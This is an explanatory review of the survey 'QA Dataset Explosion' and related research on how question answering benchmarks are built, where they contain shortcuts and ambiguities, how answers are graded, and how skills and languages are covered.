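# "QA Dataset Explosion": Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein on what question answering benchmarks test

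## What the survey is and why it was written

In question answering (QA), a computer system is given a problem in the form of a question and must answer it. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, use QA to build products such as search engines and digital assistants, and to measure how well a system handles language. For measurement, they need collections of questions with known answers. *QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2021) sorts more than two hundred such collections by form, subject matter and the abilities their makers hoped to test.

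The survey is about measurement and makes no argument about existential risk from AI. The remark most relevant to safety is that developers should find out where a system succeeds and fails before they deploy it.

### Benchmarks and shortcuts

Reading comprehension (RC) is question answering about a given text, meant to test whether a system understood it. A typical item pairs a paragraph from Wikipedia with a question and a reference answer. A benchmark is a dataset with a scoring rule for comparing systems. Most datasets in the survey have two parts. Developers fit a system to the training data, which contains questions and their answers, and then score it on test data they held back. The same people usually write both parts, so their habits leave the same traces in both.

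A shortcut is a pattern in the data that makes it possible to predict the correct answer without using the skill being tested. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger (2019), in *What Question Answering can Learn from Trivia Nerds*, give an example from SQuAD, a dataset of about 100,000 questions that paid online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. The question begins "Along with Canada and the United Kingdom, what country". Anyone can ignore the rest, find where the paragraph lists Canada and the UK together, and copy the third country in the list. This gives the correct answer, Australia, without any understanding of what the question is about.

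### The boom of 2013 to 2020

Rogers and her co-authors compare the growth of NLP data in these years to the Cambrian explosion, when the fossil record shows a vast increase in the number of living species. They say crowdsourcing made this growth possible. Crowdsourcing means paying large numbers of people online to do short tasks, in this case writing questions and marking answers. Deep learning models, which learn by adjusting many internal numbers to fit examples, needed far more data than a few experts could write, and crowd workers could supply it.

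The demand came partly from researchers who wanted to move on from predicting linguistic structure, such as the part of speech of each word, to "natural language understanding". Rogers and colleagues say this notion is still vague, and each group pursued it in its own direction. Demand also came from companies that wanted question answering for search, chatbots and personal assistants. Groups coordinated little beyond watching what competing labs were doing.

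In December 2020, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) gave a tutorial at the COLING conference on computational linguistics, *A guide to the dataset explosion in QA, NLI, and commonsense reasoning*, for practitioners "lost in dozens of the recent datasets". They counted over 100 datasets for QA alone, more than 40 of them published since 2018. One reason there were so many was that systems "solved" most new datasets very soon after publication, as happened with CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages. A solved benchmark no longer separates good systems from better ones, so researchers build a harder one.

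Rogers and Rumshisky attributed the quick successes largely to annotation artifacts, which are regularities that question writers unintentionally leave in the data. Their evidence came from other people's experiments, the simplest of which withheld part of the input. In natural language inference (NLI), a system receives a premise and a second sentence and must decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues found in 2018 that a system could get 67% of one large NLI dataset right, and 53% of another, without seeing the premise. Random guessing among the three labels would get about a third right.

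Other experimenters kept the full input but altered it. According to the tutorial slides by Rogers and Rumshisky, Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to each SQuAD text and tested 16 published models. The models' average F1, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between a system's answer and the reference answer, fell from 75 to 36. Rychalska and colleagues replaced verbs in SQuAD questions with their opposites, and a well-known system called DrQA gave the same answer in 90.5% of cases. Ko and colleagues trained a model on examples in which the answer was always in the first sentence of the text. It scored about 37 on ordinary test questions, compared with 85 when trained on the same amount of randomly chosen data.

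These numbers all describe models from before 2021, so they don't show how often a current system would fail in the same way. They are better evidence about the datasets. If a system can answer two thirds of the items with half the input missing, it can score 67% on that dataset without comparing the two sentences, which is what the task was supposed to test.

### The survey, its authors and its limits

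All three authors had built datasets of the kind they later classified. Anna Rogers, of the University of Copenhagen and the Japanese research institute RIKEN, had led the work on QuAIL, a multiple-choice dataset balanced across question types. Matt Gardner, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States, was a co-author of DROP, whose questions require numerical operations on the contents of a paragraph. As workers wrote questions for DROP, its makers tested them on an existing model and rejected those it could already answer. Gardner had also worked on grading freely written answers. Isabelle Augenstein, also of Copenhagen, had helped to make SubjQA, a set of questions about product and service reviews that labels how subjective the answers are, and MultiFC, a collection of real-world claims for automatic fact-checking.

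Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein posted the survey in July 2021 and revised it in September 2022, and ACM Computing Surveys published it on 2 February 2023. In the first abstract, they promised to discuss "reasoning types" in question answering. In the abstract of the journal version, *QA Dataset Explosion* (2023), they wrote instead of "skills" that systems "are supposed to acquire". The change matters because reasoning, in logic and philosophy, means drawing a conclusion from premises, and "skill" also covers the much else that QA datasets test, such as working out which earlier person the word "he" refers to. They also moved the review of languages other than English into supplementary material for the journal version.

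Both abstracts mention more than 80 new datasets in "the past two years". That count was already in the abstract in July 2021, so it covers the years just before then, not those just before the journal publication.

Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein acknowledge what they left out. They cover datasets but not the models trained on them because, they say, work on data has grown too large for one survey to treat both. Most of their examples are in English because most of the datasets are. They also offer no quantitative analysis. They didn't count how many of the two hundred datasets fall into each class or how often features occur together, so a reader can learn that a certain kind of dataset exists, or that they knew of none, but not how common it is.

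### Information-seeking and probing questions

Rogers and colleagues consider the asker's intention the most fundamental distinction among QA datasets. An information-seeking question comes from someone who wants an answer they don't know. These questions tend to come from users of Google Search, Reddit or Stack Overflow, usually without accompanying text and almost never as multiple choice. A probing question tests whether another person or a system can give an answer the asker already knows. Exam writers and crowd workers write most of these, typically about a particular paragraph or image. Researchers loosely use "QA" more often for information-seeking questions and "RC" more often for probing ones.

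Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber, in *Evaluation Paradigms in Question Answering*, trace a similar division to two older branches of research. Researchers in the first, which descends from Alan Turing's work on machine intelligence at Manchester, value more intelligent systems. Those in the second, which descends from Cyril Cleverdon's comparison of library card catalogue indices at Cranfield, value systems that appeal to their users. Benchmark builders therefore have to decide what the score is for before they write or collect any questions.

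The best-known argument for using real queries comes from *Natural Questions*, in which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues released a dataset of queries to Google Search. They argued that a system that solved it would be useful, and that this made the dataset a better benchmark than exam questions or trivia. It has 307,373 training examples, each labeled by one annotator. The development set (used to check a system while building it) and the test set have about 7,800 examples each, with five annotators per example.

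"Natural" needs qualification here, because the makers kept only queries of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short time. They then filtered for phrases that looked like questions and dropped any query without a Wikipedia page among its top five search results. Rogers and her co-authors add that Google queries do not represent the questions a person asks in a day, and doubt that a natural distribution over all questions is a useful concept.

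The greater difficulty is ambiguity. For *AmbigQA*, Min, Michael and colleagues (2020) took 14,042 questions from the open-domain version of Natural Questions, in which a system gets the question but no page to read, and paid workers to search Wikipedia for every plausible answer. A question about when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out has two answers, because it premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and reached cinemas on 16 November. A question about how many career sacks the American football player Clay Matthews has also has two, because a father and son share the name; the father had 69.5 and the son 91.5. In a sample of 100 items, the most common source of ambiguity was an unclear reference to an event (39%), followed by an unclear property (27%) and an unclear person or thing (23%).

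The survey cites this work when it says that nearly half of the questions in Natural Questions are ambiguous. That fits the training data, where 47% of questions had more than one answer, but the share was about 51% in the development data and 56% in the test data. Min and colleagues suspect that the training figure is slightly low because only one worker looked at each question. They say the test figure is higher because the test set over-samples difficult questions.

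How alarming the estimate is depends on what counts as ambiguous. Most people who ask when a film came out don't mean the premiere, so counting its date as a rival answer is generous. The two Clay Matthewses are a stronger example of ambiguity. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had told the original annotators to reject ambiguous questions, but the annotators judged each question before they saw the Wikipedia page, and many of these ambiguities become clear only when someone reads about the subject. When four experts later examined the paragraph-length answers, they judged 59% plainly correct, 10% wrong and 31% correct but debatable.

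Ambiguous questions can harm a benchmark even if users really do ask them. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger give the example of a query about the year the US hockey team won the Olympics. The reference answers, 1960 and 1980, omit the American women's wins in 1998 and 2018 and fit only ice hockey, though the user could have meant field hockey. A system can therefore gain credit because it happens to make the same assumptions, while another loses the point for a defensible answer.

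Flawed questions also make systems harder to compare. Boyd-Graber and Börschinger simulated how many test questions it takes to tell two systems apart with 95% confidence. If every question helps to separate them, 2,500 may be enough. If three quarters are too easy, too hard or wrongly annotated, the number rises to 15,000.

Ambiguity remains a problem for newer models. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) tested large language models on Min and colleagues' questions and found that they still generally did better on the unambiguous ones, with or without retrieved text. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein argue that a system for real users should be able to handle ambiguous questions, but that such questions are hard to use as a benchmark. That seems right, since a dataset of raw queries can test a product fairly and still be a poor way to rank two systems with similar scores.

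Probing questions let researchers control what a test covers. People rarely type complex questions into a search engine because they don't expect it to handle them, so a sample of real queries will contain few. A researcher who wants to study a rare and difficult construction can instead commission a thousand examples of it.

People who write questions on request write them in patterned ways. SQuAD's workers had the paragraph in front of them and often borrowed its wording, which makes the answer easy to find by matching words. Rogers and colleagues doubt that exams for human students are ideal for machines either, even though experts wrote them with care. They are especially doubtful when an exam comes with a large training set, because a model can find patterns in it that no student would have the chance to learn.

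The two kinds of question overlap in practice. "Which program at Notre Dame offers a Master of Education degree?" could come from someone applying to the university, but it is from SQuAD, and its writer had just read the answer. The wording alone is not enough to tell which kind it is. Conversely, if a dataset's makers pair a real search query with a single document that probably contains the answer, the system's task is much the same as in a reading test. Some makers mix the two kinds on purpose by showing workers an opening passage and collecting the questions they still have after reading it, which need further text to answer.

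## Choosing the format, evidence, domain and language of a dataset

A benchmark may not need questions at all. In *Question Answering is a Format; When is it Useful?*, Gardner, Berant and colleagues (2019) proposed testing this by replacing each question in the dataset with an ID number. If the task stays essentially the same, a system doesn't need to understand the questions, and another format will usually work better.

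If every film review in a dataset is paired with the question "What is the sentiment?", one number can stand for all the questions. The task is to sort reviews into positive and negative, and the question adds nothing. "When was [PERSON] born?" needs two numbers, one for the template and one for the person. With enough training data, a system can memorize that the first number means "find a birth date", so Gardner and colleagues call this slot filling, which means supplying the missing value in a fixed record. In a dataset of open-ended questions such as "What's the fastest route to the hospital?", nearly every question would need its own number. A test question's number would not have appeared in the training data, so the system has to read the words.

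The line between datasets that count as question answering and those that don't isn't sharp. A program generates the questions in CLEVR, a dataset about images, from a grammar, but Gardner and colleagues still count it as question answering because a system has to work out how the parts of each question combine. Rogers and colleagues, who adopt the test in their survey, add that a few dozen templates could reproduce some published QA datasets, and that these were still useful.

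Writing questions that a system needn't understand can also have a practical purpose. Levy and colleagues turned the task of finding relations in a text into questions so that a model trained on SQuAD could attempt it. This worked because the two tasks were very similar. McCann and colleagues recast translation, summarization and other dissimilar tasks as questions and trained one model on all of them, but it usually did worse than models trained on each task separately.

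### Question and answer formats

Rogers and colleagues illustrate their four question formats with the sentence "Einstein was born in 1879". A designer can write a natural-language question ("When was Einstein born?") or a search-style query ("Which year Einstein born"). The cloze format removes part of a sentence for the system to restore ("Einstein was born in ___"). In the completion format, the system gets the start of a text and usually chooses among several endings.

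Cloze items are cheap to produce because a program can delete words from existing text, but the designer has little control over what is needed to fill the gap. It might be a fact found only in this passage, general knowledge, or the word that usually comes next. Completion items tend to cost more, since crowd workers typically write the endings. Queries are closest to what people type into a search engine, but "natural" datasets mostly exclude them.

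The same sentence also serves for the four answer formats:

| Answer format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | When was Einstein born? | "1879", the fifth word of the text |
| Multiple-choice | When was Einstein born? (a) 1879 (b) 1880 | (a) |
| Categorical | Was Einstein born in 1880? | No |
| Freeform | When was Einstein born? | "1879", in the system's own words |

In the extractive format, the system selects its answer from the text. Workers only need to write questions and highlight answers, and the limited range of possible answers makes it easier to define a correct one. But the designer can ask only about what the text states outright, so it is hard to ask what the author intended or what the text implies.

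The strictest measure for grading answers, exact match, can reject valid ones because it gives credit only if the answer is the same string as the reference. Möller, Risch and Pietsch (2021), in *GermanQuAD and GermanDPR*, give the example of a question about what Deng Xiaoping proposed in the 1980s. The reference answer was "that there should be only one China". Their model chose "the reunification of China", which they considered equally valid but which gets no credit under exact match.

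On Möller and colleagues' test set, the model's answer overlapped with a reference answer for 80% of "what" questions and 85% of "when" questions, but the exact-match scores were 42% and 72%. Most of the exact-match gap between the two question types probably comes from answer length, since there is less room for disagreement about where a date begins and ends. To reduce this problem, Möller and colleagues collected three answers for nearly every test question.

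A categorical question has a fixed set of possible answers, such as yes and no, so a program can grade it. But the fixed set limits what the designer can ask. Many datasets of questions about images allow only answers that occurred in the training data, so no test question can have a new answer. A system that guesses will also get about half of yes/no questions right if the two answers are equally common.

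Multiple choice allows a much wider range of questions, because the answer doesn't have to appear in the text. The writer also decides which wrong answers the system must reject, and grading only requires comparing letters. The format depends on good distractors, the incorrect options. Teachers learn to make every option plausible and give them all the same form, but Rogers and colleagues warn that the same things aren't difficult for humans and machines. A nonsensical option that any student would dismiss can mislead a model, and a carefully written item may be easy for a model that has learned which words tend to occur together.

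In the freeform format, the system writes its own answer. A designer can ask any question, and can convert an item from any other format by having the system write the answer instead of selecting it. Grading is difficult because most questions have many acceptable answers, and a grader must judge whether each answer is both true and well written. In 2022 Rogers and colleagues described both problems as "far from being solved".

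### How much evidence to supply

A designer also chooses how much evidence to give the system, and Rogers and colleagues distinguish four amounts. With a single source, the system gets one text that contains the answer, as in SQuAD. With multiple sources, it gets a collection, such as a set of web snippets, and has to find the one that contains the answer. With a partial source, it gets a text that is necessary but not sufficient for answering the question. For example, if the text says only that Einstein was born in Ulm and the question is which country he was born in, the system also needs the fact that Ulm is in Germany. With no source, it relies on what it memorized in training or can look up.

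The amount of evidence that datasets provide varies along a continuum. TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, has 95,000 questions but 650,000 combinations of question, answer and document, and each combination is a single-source problem. As the amount of evidence grows, more of the task becomes search, and it is harder to judge a system's reading from a wrong answer, because the system may have misread the right page or never found it. Datasets with long texts also tend to have simpler questions, because difficult questions about long texts are harder to write.

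The evidence can also be a table, an image, a recording or a video. Rogers and colleagues say the biggest challenge with these formats is making sure that a system needs every input. For example, a model might name the most prominent object in a picture and ignore the question. They also note a shortage of spoken questions. Companies that run voice assistants must have many, but releasing them would raise ethical problems and hurt the companies' business interests.

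### Multiple choice without the question

Multiple choice has remained popular largely because it avoids the problem of grading free answers. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. The share it gets right, its choices-only accuracy, measures how much a system can score from the options alone. If a benchmark had no training data, they trained the model on half of the test items and scored it on the other half.

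On MMLU, a set of four-option questions on 57 subjects, the model reached 39%, compared with 25% by chance. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, it reached 41%, compared with 10% by chance. It did slightly better even though the additional options should have made guessing much harder. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional options, and Chandak and colleagues think that the growing use of model-written distractors makes the problem worse. On MMMU-Pro, which asks about images and also has ten options, the model got 51% right without the image or the question. Rogers and colleagues had warned about this kind of failure.

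Attempts to remove such cues don't always work. In HellaSwag, a model has to choose the most sensible continuation of a text. GoldenSwag is a version of HellaSwag filtered partly to make it harder to answer from the options alone. Chandak and colleagues' model, which saw only the options, scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

These numbers measure how much the options alone reveal about the answer, but a model that sees the whole item may not use that information. Chandak and colleagues make the same caveat. When they prompted Qwen3-4B with just the MMLU-Pro options, without the special training, it got only 23% right.

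A model can also choose the right answer without seeing the question for a legitimate reason. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from three benchmarks, and all of them beat chance. GPT-5 got 56% right on ARC, a set of school science questions. They then analyzed 180 reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers.

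Some traces contained shallow cues. One model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Another picked a car engine over a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer, the model no longer answered correctly without the question.

In other traces, the model guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, its guess matched the original question 83% of the time when it chose the right option and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong one. A model that reconstructs a question and answers it has used some of the knowledge the item is supposed to test, so choices-only accuracy overstates how many items are broken. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and Balepur and colleagues could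 not rule out that the models had seen some items in training.

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into a tool for finding flawed items. It uses language models to check whether an item appears online, has a shortcut, or breaks any of 19 rules that educators use for writing exam questions. An item counts as having a shortcut only if models choose the right option without seeing the question and fail to infer what the question was. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the second condition reduced the share of items counted as having a shortcut from 83% to 6%.

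In samples of up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, the tool found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online, and every HellaSwag item broke at least two writing rules. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the rest, and they averaged lower on the rule-breaking items in every benchmark that had both kinds. Removing the badly written items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first in the ranking and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

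MMLU-Pro is another example of a repair introducing a new fault. The tool found that 10% of items in MMLU and 22% in MMLU-Pro had a correct option marked as wrong. One item is about how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The reference answer is "zero", and "does not change" is listed as a wrong option.

BenchMarker found shortcuts in 12% of items in both MMLU and MMLU-Pro, whereas Chandak and colleagues found MMLU-Pro much more vulnerable. The likely reason is that they trained their model on the answer options, so it could learn the habits of whoever wrote the distractors, while BenchMarker only prompts models. The trained model's result therefore matters more to a designer who releases a large training set. BenchMarker agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time on shortcuts and writing errors, and 71% of the time on whether an item was online, where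 it mostly erred by missing copies that people had found.

### Grading free answers against a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose dropping the answer options. In answer matching, the system is given only the question and writes an answer. A second model then decides whether that answer means the same thing as a reference answer. This is easier than judging correctness without a reference, because the second model doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself.

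They first tried this on MATH, a set of mathematics problems whose free-form answers a program can check by fixed rules. They measured how closely each grading method agreed with that program, item by item, using Scott's π, which is (A − E) / (1 − E). A is the share of items on which two graders agree, and E is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often they mark answers correct. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

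Answer matching with a very small model scored 0.97. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mainly because it gave credit for problems the system could not solve without the options. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 0.72 when judging the answers without a reference and 0.98 with one.

In another variant, the model had to accept or reject each option separately. Its overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43, so two methods can give a model nearly the same score while marking different problems as solved.

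A program could already grade MATH, so the more important test used MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, whose answers are in ordinary language. Human graders marked responses from four leading models, and answer matching agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Answer matching also cost no more than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when they have options to consider.

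These results overturn part of the 2022 view. A cheap model can now grade a free response about as well as a person if the question has one correct answer and a written reference for it. But many multiple-choice questions no longer have a single correct answer once the options are removed. Chandak and colleagues had to discard more than half of the items, and the rest leaned toward science and mathematics. They did not study questions with several distinct correct answers, and they say the method does not suit tasks such as summarization. They also did not test whether a system could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Rogers and colleagues' assessment still holds for long answers, where there may be no single reference to match.

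### What "domain" means

Researchers say that a system trained in one domain may fail in another, but they use "domain" to mean different things. Rogers and colleagues found that in work on QA it usually means either topic or genre. For example, health is a topic, while encyclopedia articles and forum posts are genres that can cover it. Rogers and colleagues classify datasets mainly by genre.

Some researchers use "open-domain" to mean that the questions can be about anything, and others to mean that the system gets no text and must find its own. A designer who claims that a dataset covers several domains should say whether they differ in topic or genre. MMQA, an English and Hindi dataset, covers tourism, history and diseases, but all its texts are web articles. CoQA covers several genres, including children's stories, news, exam passages and Reddit posts.

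Wikipedia is probably the most common source. Rogers and colleagues found surprisingly little use of fiction, although much of it is free of copyright, and they found a lack of freely usable news text. They put the most stress on the lack of data for areas with neither commercial backing nor a ready supply of questions online, such as chatbots that answer common questions for schools and nonprofit organizations.

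### Why English results mislead

A system can often find an answer in an English text by looking for the words of the question, as the SQuAD example showed, partly because English words change little from sentence to sentence. For *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) collected questions in English and ten very different languages and found many cases where such matching would be much harder. In a Russian question about the distance from Uranus to Earth, the planets are written "Уран" and "Земли", but in the passage with the answer they are "Ураном" and "Землёй", because the grammar requires different endings. A typical Finnish noun has about 140 forms. Rogers and colleagues conclude that a focus on English creates a false impression of progress, since researchers may have solved only the part of the problem that is easy in English.

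The cheapest way to make a dataset in another language is to translate an English one, but the result keeps many features of the original. Translators tend to preserve the English word order and write more formally than usual. The topics also stay the same. A Bengali speaker asked Clark and colleagues what sapodilla tastes like, a fruit that a dataset translated from English would be unlikely to mention. Translated questions may also have no answer in the texts available in the other language. XQuAD, a translation of part of SQuAD into ten languages, avoids this problem because it includes translations of the texts as well.

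Clark and colleagues instead showed people the first 100 characters of a Wikipedia article and asked them to write questions they wanted answered. In Russian, these questions shared an average of 0.16 words with the text around the answer, compared with 1.13 in XQuAD. SQuAD's writers had seen the answers, and the overlap is high in English as well, so translation isn't the only cause, but it carried the weakness into Russian. Rogers and colleagues doubt that prompted questions fully reflect what people want to know, but such questions are surely closer to it than translations of someone else's.

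Few languages had datasets of their own in 2022. Rogers and colleagues wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, even German did not necessarily have any. This was wrong, because Möller and colleagues had released GermanQuAD, with 13,722 question-and-answer pairs written in German, in April 2021, three months before the survey first appeared. But the GermanQuAD experiments support the survey's broader point about translation. A German model trained on machine-translated SQuAD did worse than one also trained on GermanQuAD, and even worse than a multilingual model trained only on English questions.

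There is now much more data, but it is very uneven across languages. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (2025) covers benchmarks from 2021 to 2024 and excludes English-only ones, yet English was still the most frequent language, with nearly 1,000 occurrences. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined 51 recent benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They report that 36% of the languages appear in only one dataset, although the count they give, 48 of 219, is 22%. The ten best-resourced languages typically have tests for 14 kinds of task, while most of the 160 with the fewest resources have tests for one to three.

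Translation remains the usual way to build datasets in languages other than English. Uppadhyay and colleagues counted each language in each dataset separately and found that 56% of the material came from English. The share was highest in Europe and East Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa had the most material written in its own languages, because some projects built datasets from scratch. The datasets that covered the most languages tended to be the most translated, so a designer with a limited budget has to choose between covering many languages and collecting questions that speakers of those languages would ask.

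Answers are also harder to grade in some languages. Exact match is a poor measure for languages in which a correct answer can take many forms, and earlier studies cited by Uppadhyay and colleagues found that model graders often disagree with people in languages with little data. Answer matching may therefore not work as well in Amharic as it does in English. Developers also often don't report scores on multilingual datasets. Of 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 35% gave none.

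## Naming the skills a question tests

People who make a question answering dataset usually describe what it tests by sorting a small sample of its questions into categories. Rogers and colleagues found that these categories vary too much to be used for comparing datasets. NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, uses categories based on how the answer relates to the text. In *Linguistic Appropriateness and Pedagogic Usefulness of Reading Comprehension Questions*, Horbach, Aldabe and colleagues (2020) report that 33% of NewsQA questions need only word matching, 27% involve a paraphrase, and 20% require the reader to put information together. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, uses categories based on subject, with 31% of the questions about people, 25% asking for descriptions, 10% about places and 9% about reasons. Because the categories differ, these figures don't show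 which dataset is more demanding.

A common workaround is to count questions by their first word. Dzendzik, Foster and Vogel (2021), in *English Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, did this for 60 datasets and found relatively few questions beginning with "why", "when" or "where". About 22.5% of all the questions were "what" questions.

Counting questions by their first word is easy, but that word gives at best a rough idea of the answer. A "what" question can ask for a color, a country or a day. The first word also doesn't show how a reader gets to the answer. Answering "When was Einstein born?" requires subtraction if the text says only that he turned 26 in 1905, but not if it states his birth year.

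### Two earlier lists of skills

Before the survey, two groups had tried to label several datasets with one set of skills. For *Evaluation Metrics for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2017), Sugawara, Kido and colleagues had four annotators label 100 questions from each of six datasets with 13 "prerequisite skills". These include understanding punctuation and resolving coreference (working out which person or thing a word refers to). Questions from an expert-written exam about technical documents needed an average of 3.25 skills, compared with 1.28 for questions from SQuAD.

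The number of skills a question needed had little to do with how hard its passage was to read. By a standard readability formula, the SQuAD passages require nearly 15 years of education, while the children's stories in the MCTest dataset require fewer than four. Yet questions about the stories needed slightly more skills on average (1.56) than questions about the SQuAD passages.

Schlegel, Valentino and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Evaluation of Machine Reading Comprehension Gold Standards*, labeled 50 questions from each of six datasets. They used finer categories, splitting arithmetic into addition, subtraction, counting and so on, and labeled reasoning, background knowledge and linguistic difficulties separately. Some skills hardly appeared unless a dataset's makers had asked for them. Arithmetic was necessary for 68% of the questions from DROP, which was designed to require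 it. In datasets not designed that way, arithmetic and operations such as comparison together accounted for only 6% to 8% of questions.

### The survey's five dimensions

Rogers and her co-authors built on both lists but wanted a more systematic grouping. They describe each question along five dimensions: inference, retrieval, interpreting and manipulating input, world modeling, and multi-step reasoning.

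To infer is to accept one statement on the basis of others. In deduction, the conclusion must be true if the premises are. In induction, the premises only make it likely. In abduction, the reasoner starts from an observation and looks for the best explanation. In a story from QuAIL, a dataset Rogers led before the survey, a hunter shoots his companion through the heart with an arrow, and a question asks how soon the man died. The correct option is "instantly". The text makes this likely but doesn't state it, so the inference is inductive.

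NLP researchers had paid little attention to these distinctions. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein knew of only one dataset for deductive reasoning, which came from civil service exams. They also found a dataset about family relationships whose makers called it "inductive" because a system has to work out rules, even though the conclusions are certain.

Retrieval means knowing whether an answer exists and where to look for it. An average person isn't expected to know that Dante was born in Florence but is expected to know that bananas are yellow, so a system may need different sources for the two. A question is unanswerable if the reader can't answer it with all the information available. Rogers and colleagues separate this from an invalid question, which a person would reject instead of trying to answer. Their examples include:

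| Question | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Have you stopped beating your wife?" | It assumes that the listener used to |
| "At what age can I get a driving license?" | The answer depends on the country |
| "Can quantum mechanics and relativity be linked together?" | Physicists had not found out |
| "What was the cause of the US civil war?" | People disagree about the answer |
| "Do colorless ideas sleep furiously?" | The grammar is fine but the sentence makes no sense |
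| What do the angles of a triangle with sides of 1, 1 and 10 cm add up to? | There is no such triangle |
| "What have the Romans ever done for us?" | The speaker doesn't want an answer |

The line between unanswerable and invalid questions is less clear than the definitions suggest. A physicist wouldn't reject the question about quantum mechanics, and it also fits the definition of unanswerable because no reader had the information to answer it. A helpful person would respond to the driving question by asking which country. A designer who includes such questions therefore has to decide how each kind should be answered, since "not enough information" is a poor reply to someone who has assumed something false.

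The category of interpreting and manipulating input covers the meanings of words and numbers and the operations that language and mathematics define on them. In an example from bAbI, a set of artificial test stories, Daniel picks up a football, drops a newspaper and picks up some milk, while John takes an apple. To say what Daniel is holding, a system has to add the football and the milk to a set and remove the newspaper. Every question requires some linguistic skill, and Rogers and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably determine which skill is central.

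World modeling means building a picture of the situation in the text, including where things are, what caused what, and who knows or believes what. It comes from a psychological theory that readers mentally simulate what they read. One question about the QuAIL story is who was concerned about his companions' injuries. The text doesn't describe anyone as concerned, but one hunter asks the others whether they are hurt. World modeling also includes working out an author's intentions. Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein knew of no dataset that tested this systematically.

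Multi-step reasoning is a chain of actions on the other four dimensions. Schlegel and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-step questions. The question identifies a city only by its position, 2.1 miles to the southwest of Marietta Air Force Station, and asks how many people lived there in 2010. A reader would first find out that the city is Smyrna, Georgia, and then look up its population. But only one sentence in the supplied texts contains "2010", and it gives the answer, so a search for that number finds the answer without identifying the city.

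### Whether the dimensions are independent

Rogers and colleagues call their dimensions orthogonal. Strictly, this would mean that a question's label on one dimension gives no information about its label on another. Two of their examples can test this: "John wears white, Mary wears black. Who wears darker clothes?" and "Who played Sherlock Holmes, starred in Avengers and was born in London?" Benedict Cumberbatch fits all three conditions in the second question, while Robert Downey Jr. fits the first two but was born in New York.

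The survey discusses only some of the labels in this table. The others follow from its definitions.

| Dimension | Darker clothes | Sherlock Holmes |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Deductive, given that black is darker than white | Deductive, once the facts are known |
| Retrieval | Answerable from the text and the meanings of the color words | Answerable, but the facts have to come from elsewhere |
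| Input | Understand "darker" and compare two colors | Separate three conditions and find who meets all of them |
| World modeling | Link each person to a color | Link actors to roles, films and birthplaces |
| Multi-step | Combine two facts | Look up three kinds of fact and combine them |

The clothes example supports the claim for language and inference. If a reader were told that Mary's clothes were darker than John's, they would still have to understand "darker" but would have nothing to deduce.

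Multi-step reasoning is different because it consists of actions on the other dimensions, so the label summarizes what is already on the other four lines of the table. If the Sherlock Holmes question asked only who was born in London, answering it would take two fewer lookups and no combining of conditions, so it would no longer be multi-step.

Inference isn't fully independent either. Rogers and colleagues later say that questions that only involve interpreting unambiguous words or numbers are deductive, and that questions about the future could count as inductive because the evidence for an answer is necessarily weaker. In these cases, the label for input or world modeling determines the label for inference. Coreference appears under two dimensions, as a linguistic skill and as a way of keeping track of people in a story.

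The claim does hold in a weaker sense. A question can have a label on every dimension, and a single label such as "coreference" leaves out most of what the question requires. This weaker sense is probably the one that matters most to Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein. A designer can use the five dimensions as a checklist, but shouldn't treat five scores based on them as separate measurements.

### QuAIL: building the labels into a dataset

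The year before the survey, Rogers, Kovaleva and colleagues (2020), in *Getting Closer to AI Complete Question Answering*, tried to collect questions by skill from the start instead of labeling a sample afterward. QuAIL has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 800 texts of 300 to 350 words, divided equally among fiction, news, blogs and personal stories. For each text, crowd workers wrote questions of nine types:

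- Three types have answers in the text: facts, the order of events, and the identity of characters.
- Five types also need world knowledge: causes, characters' properties, their beliefs, what happens next, and how long events last.
- One type is unanswerable, and the correct option is "not enough information".

The researchers had difficulty getting the right type of question. They had asked for questions that require working out who a pronoun refers to, but about a quarter of the results were ordinary factual questions beginning with "who", so they renamed the type "character identity". For most of the dataset, a program checked for keywords, such as "before" or "after" in a question about the order of events. Some questions fitted several types. For example, a question about what a character believed at a certain moment involves both beliefs and time. The researchers accepted the writer's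 label in such cases.

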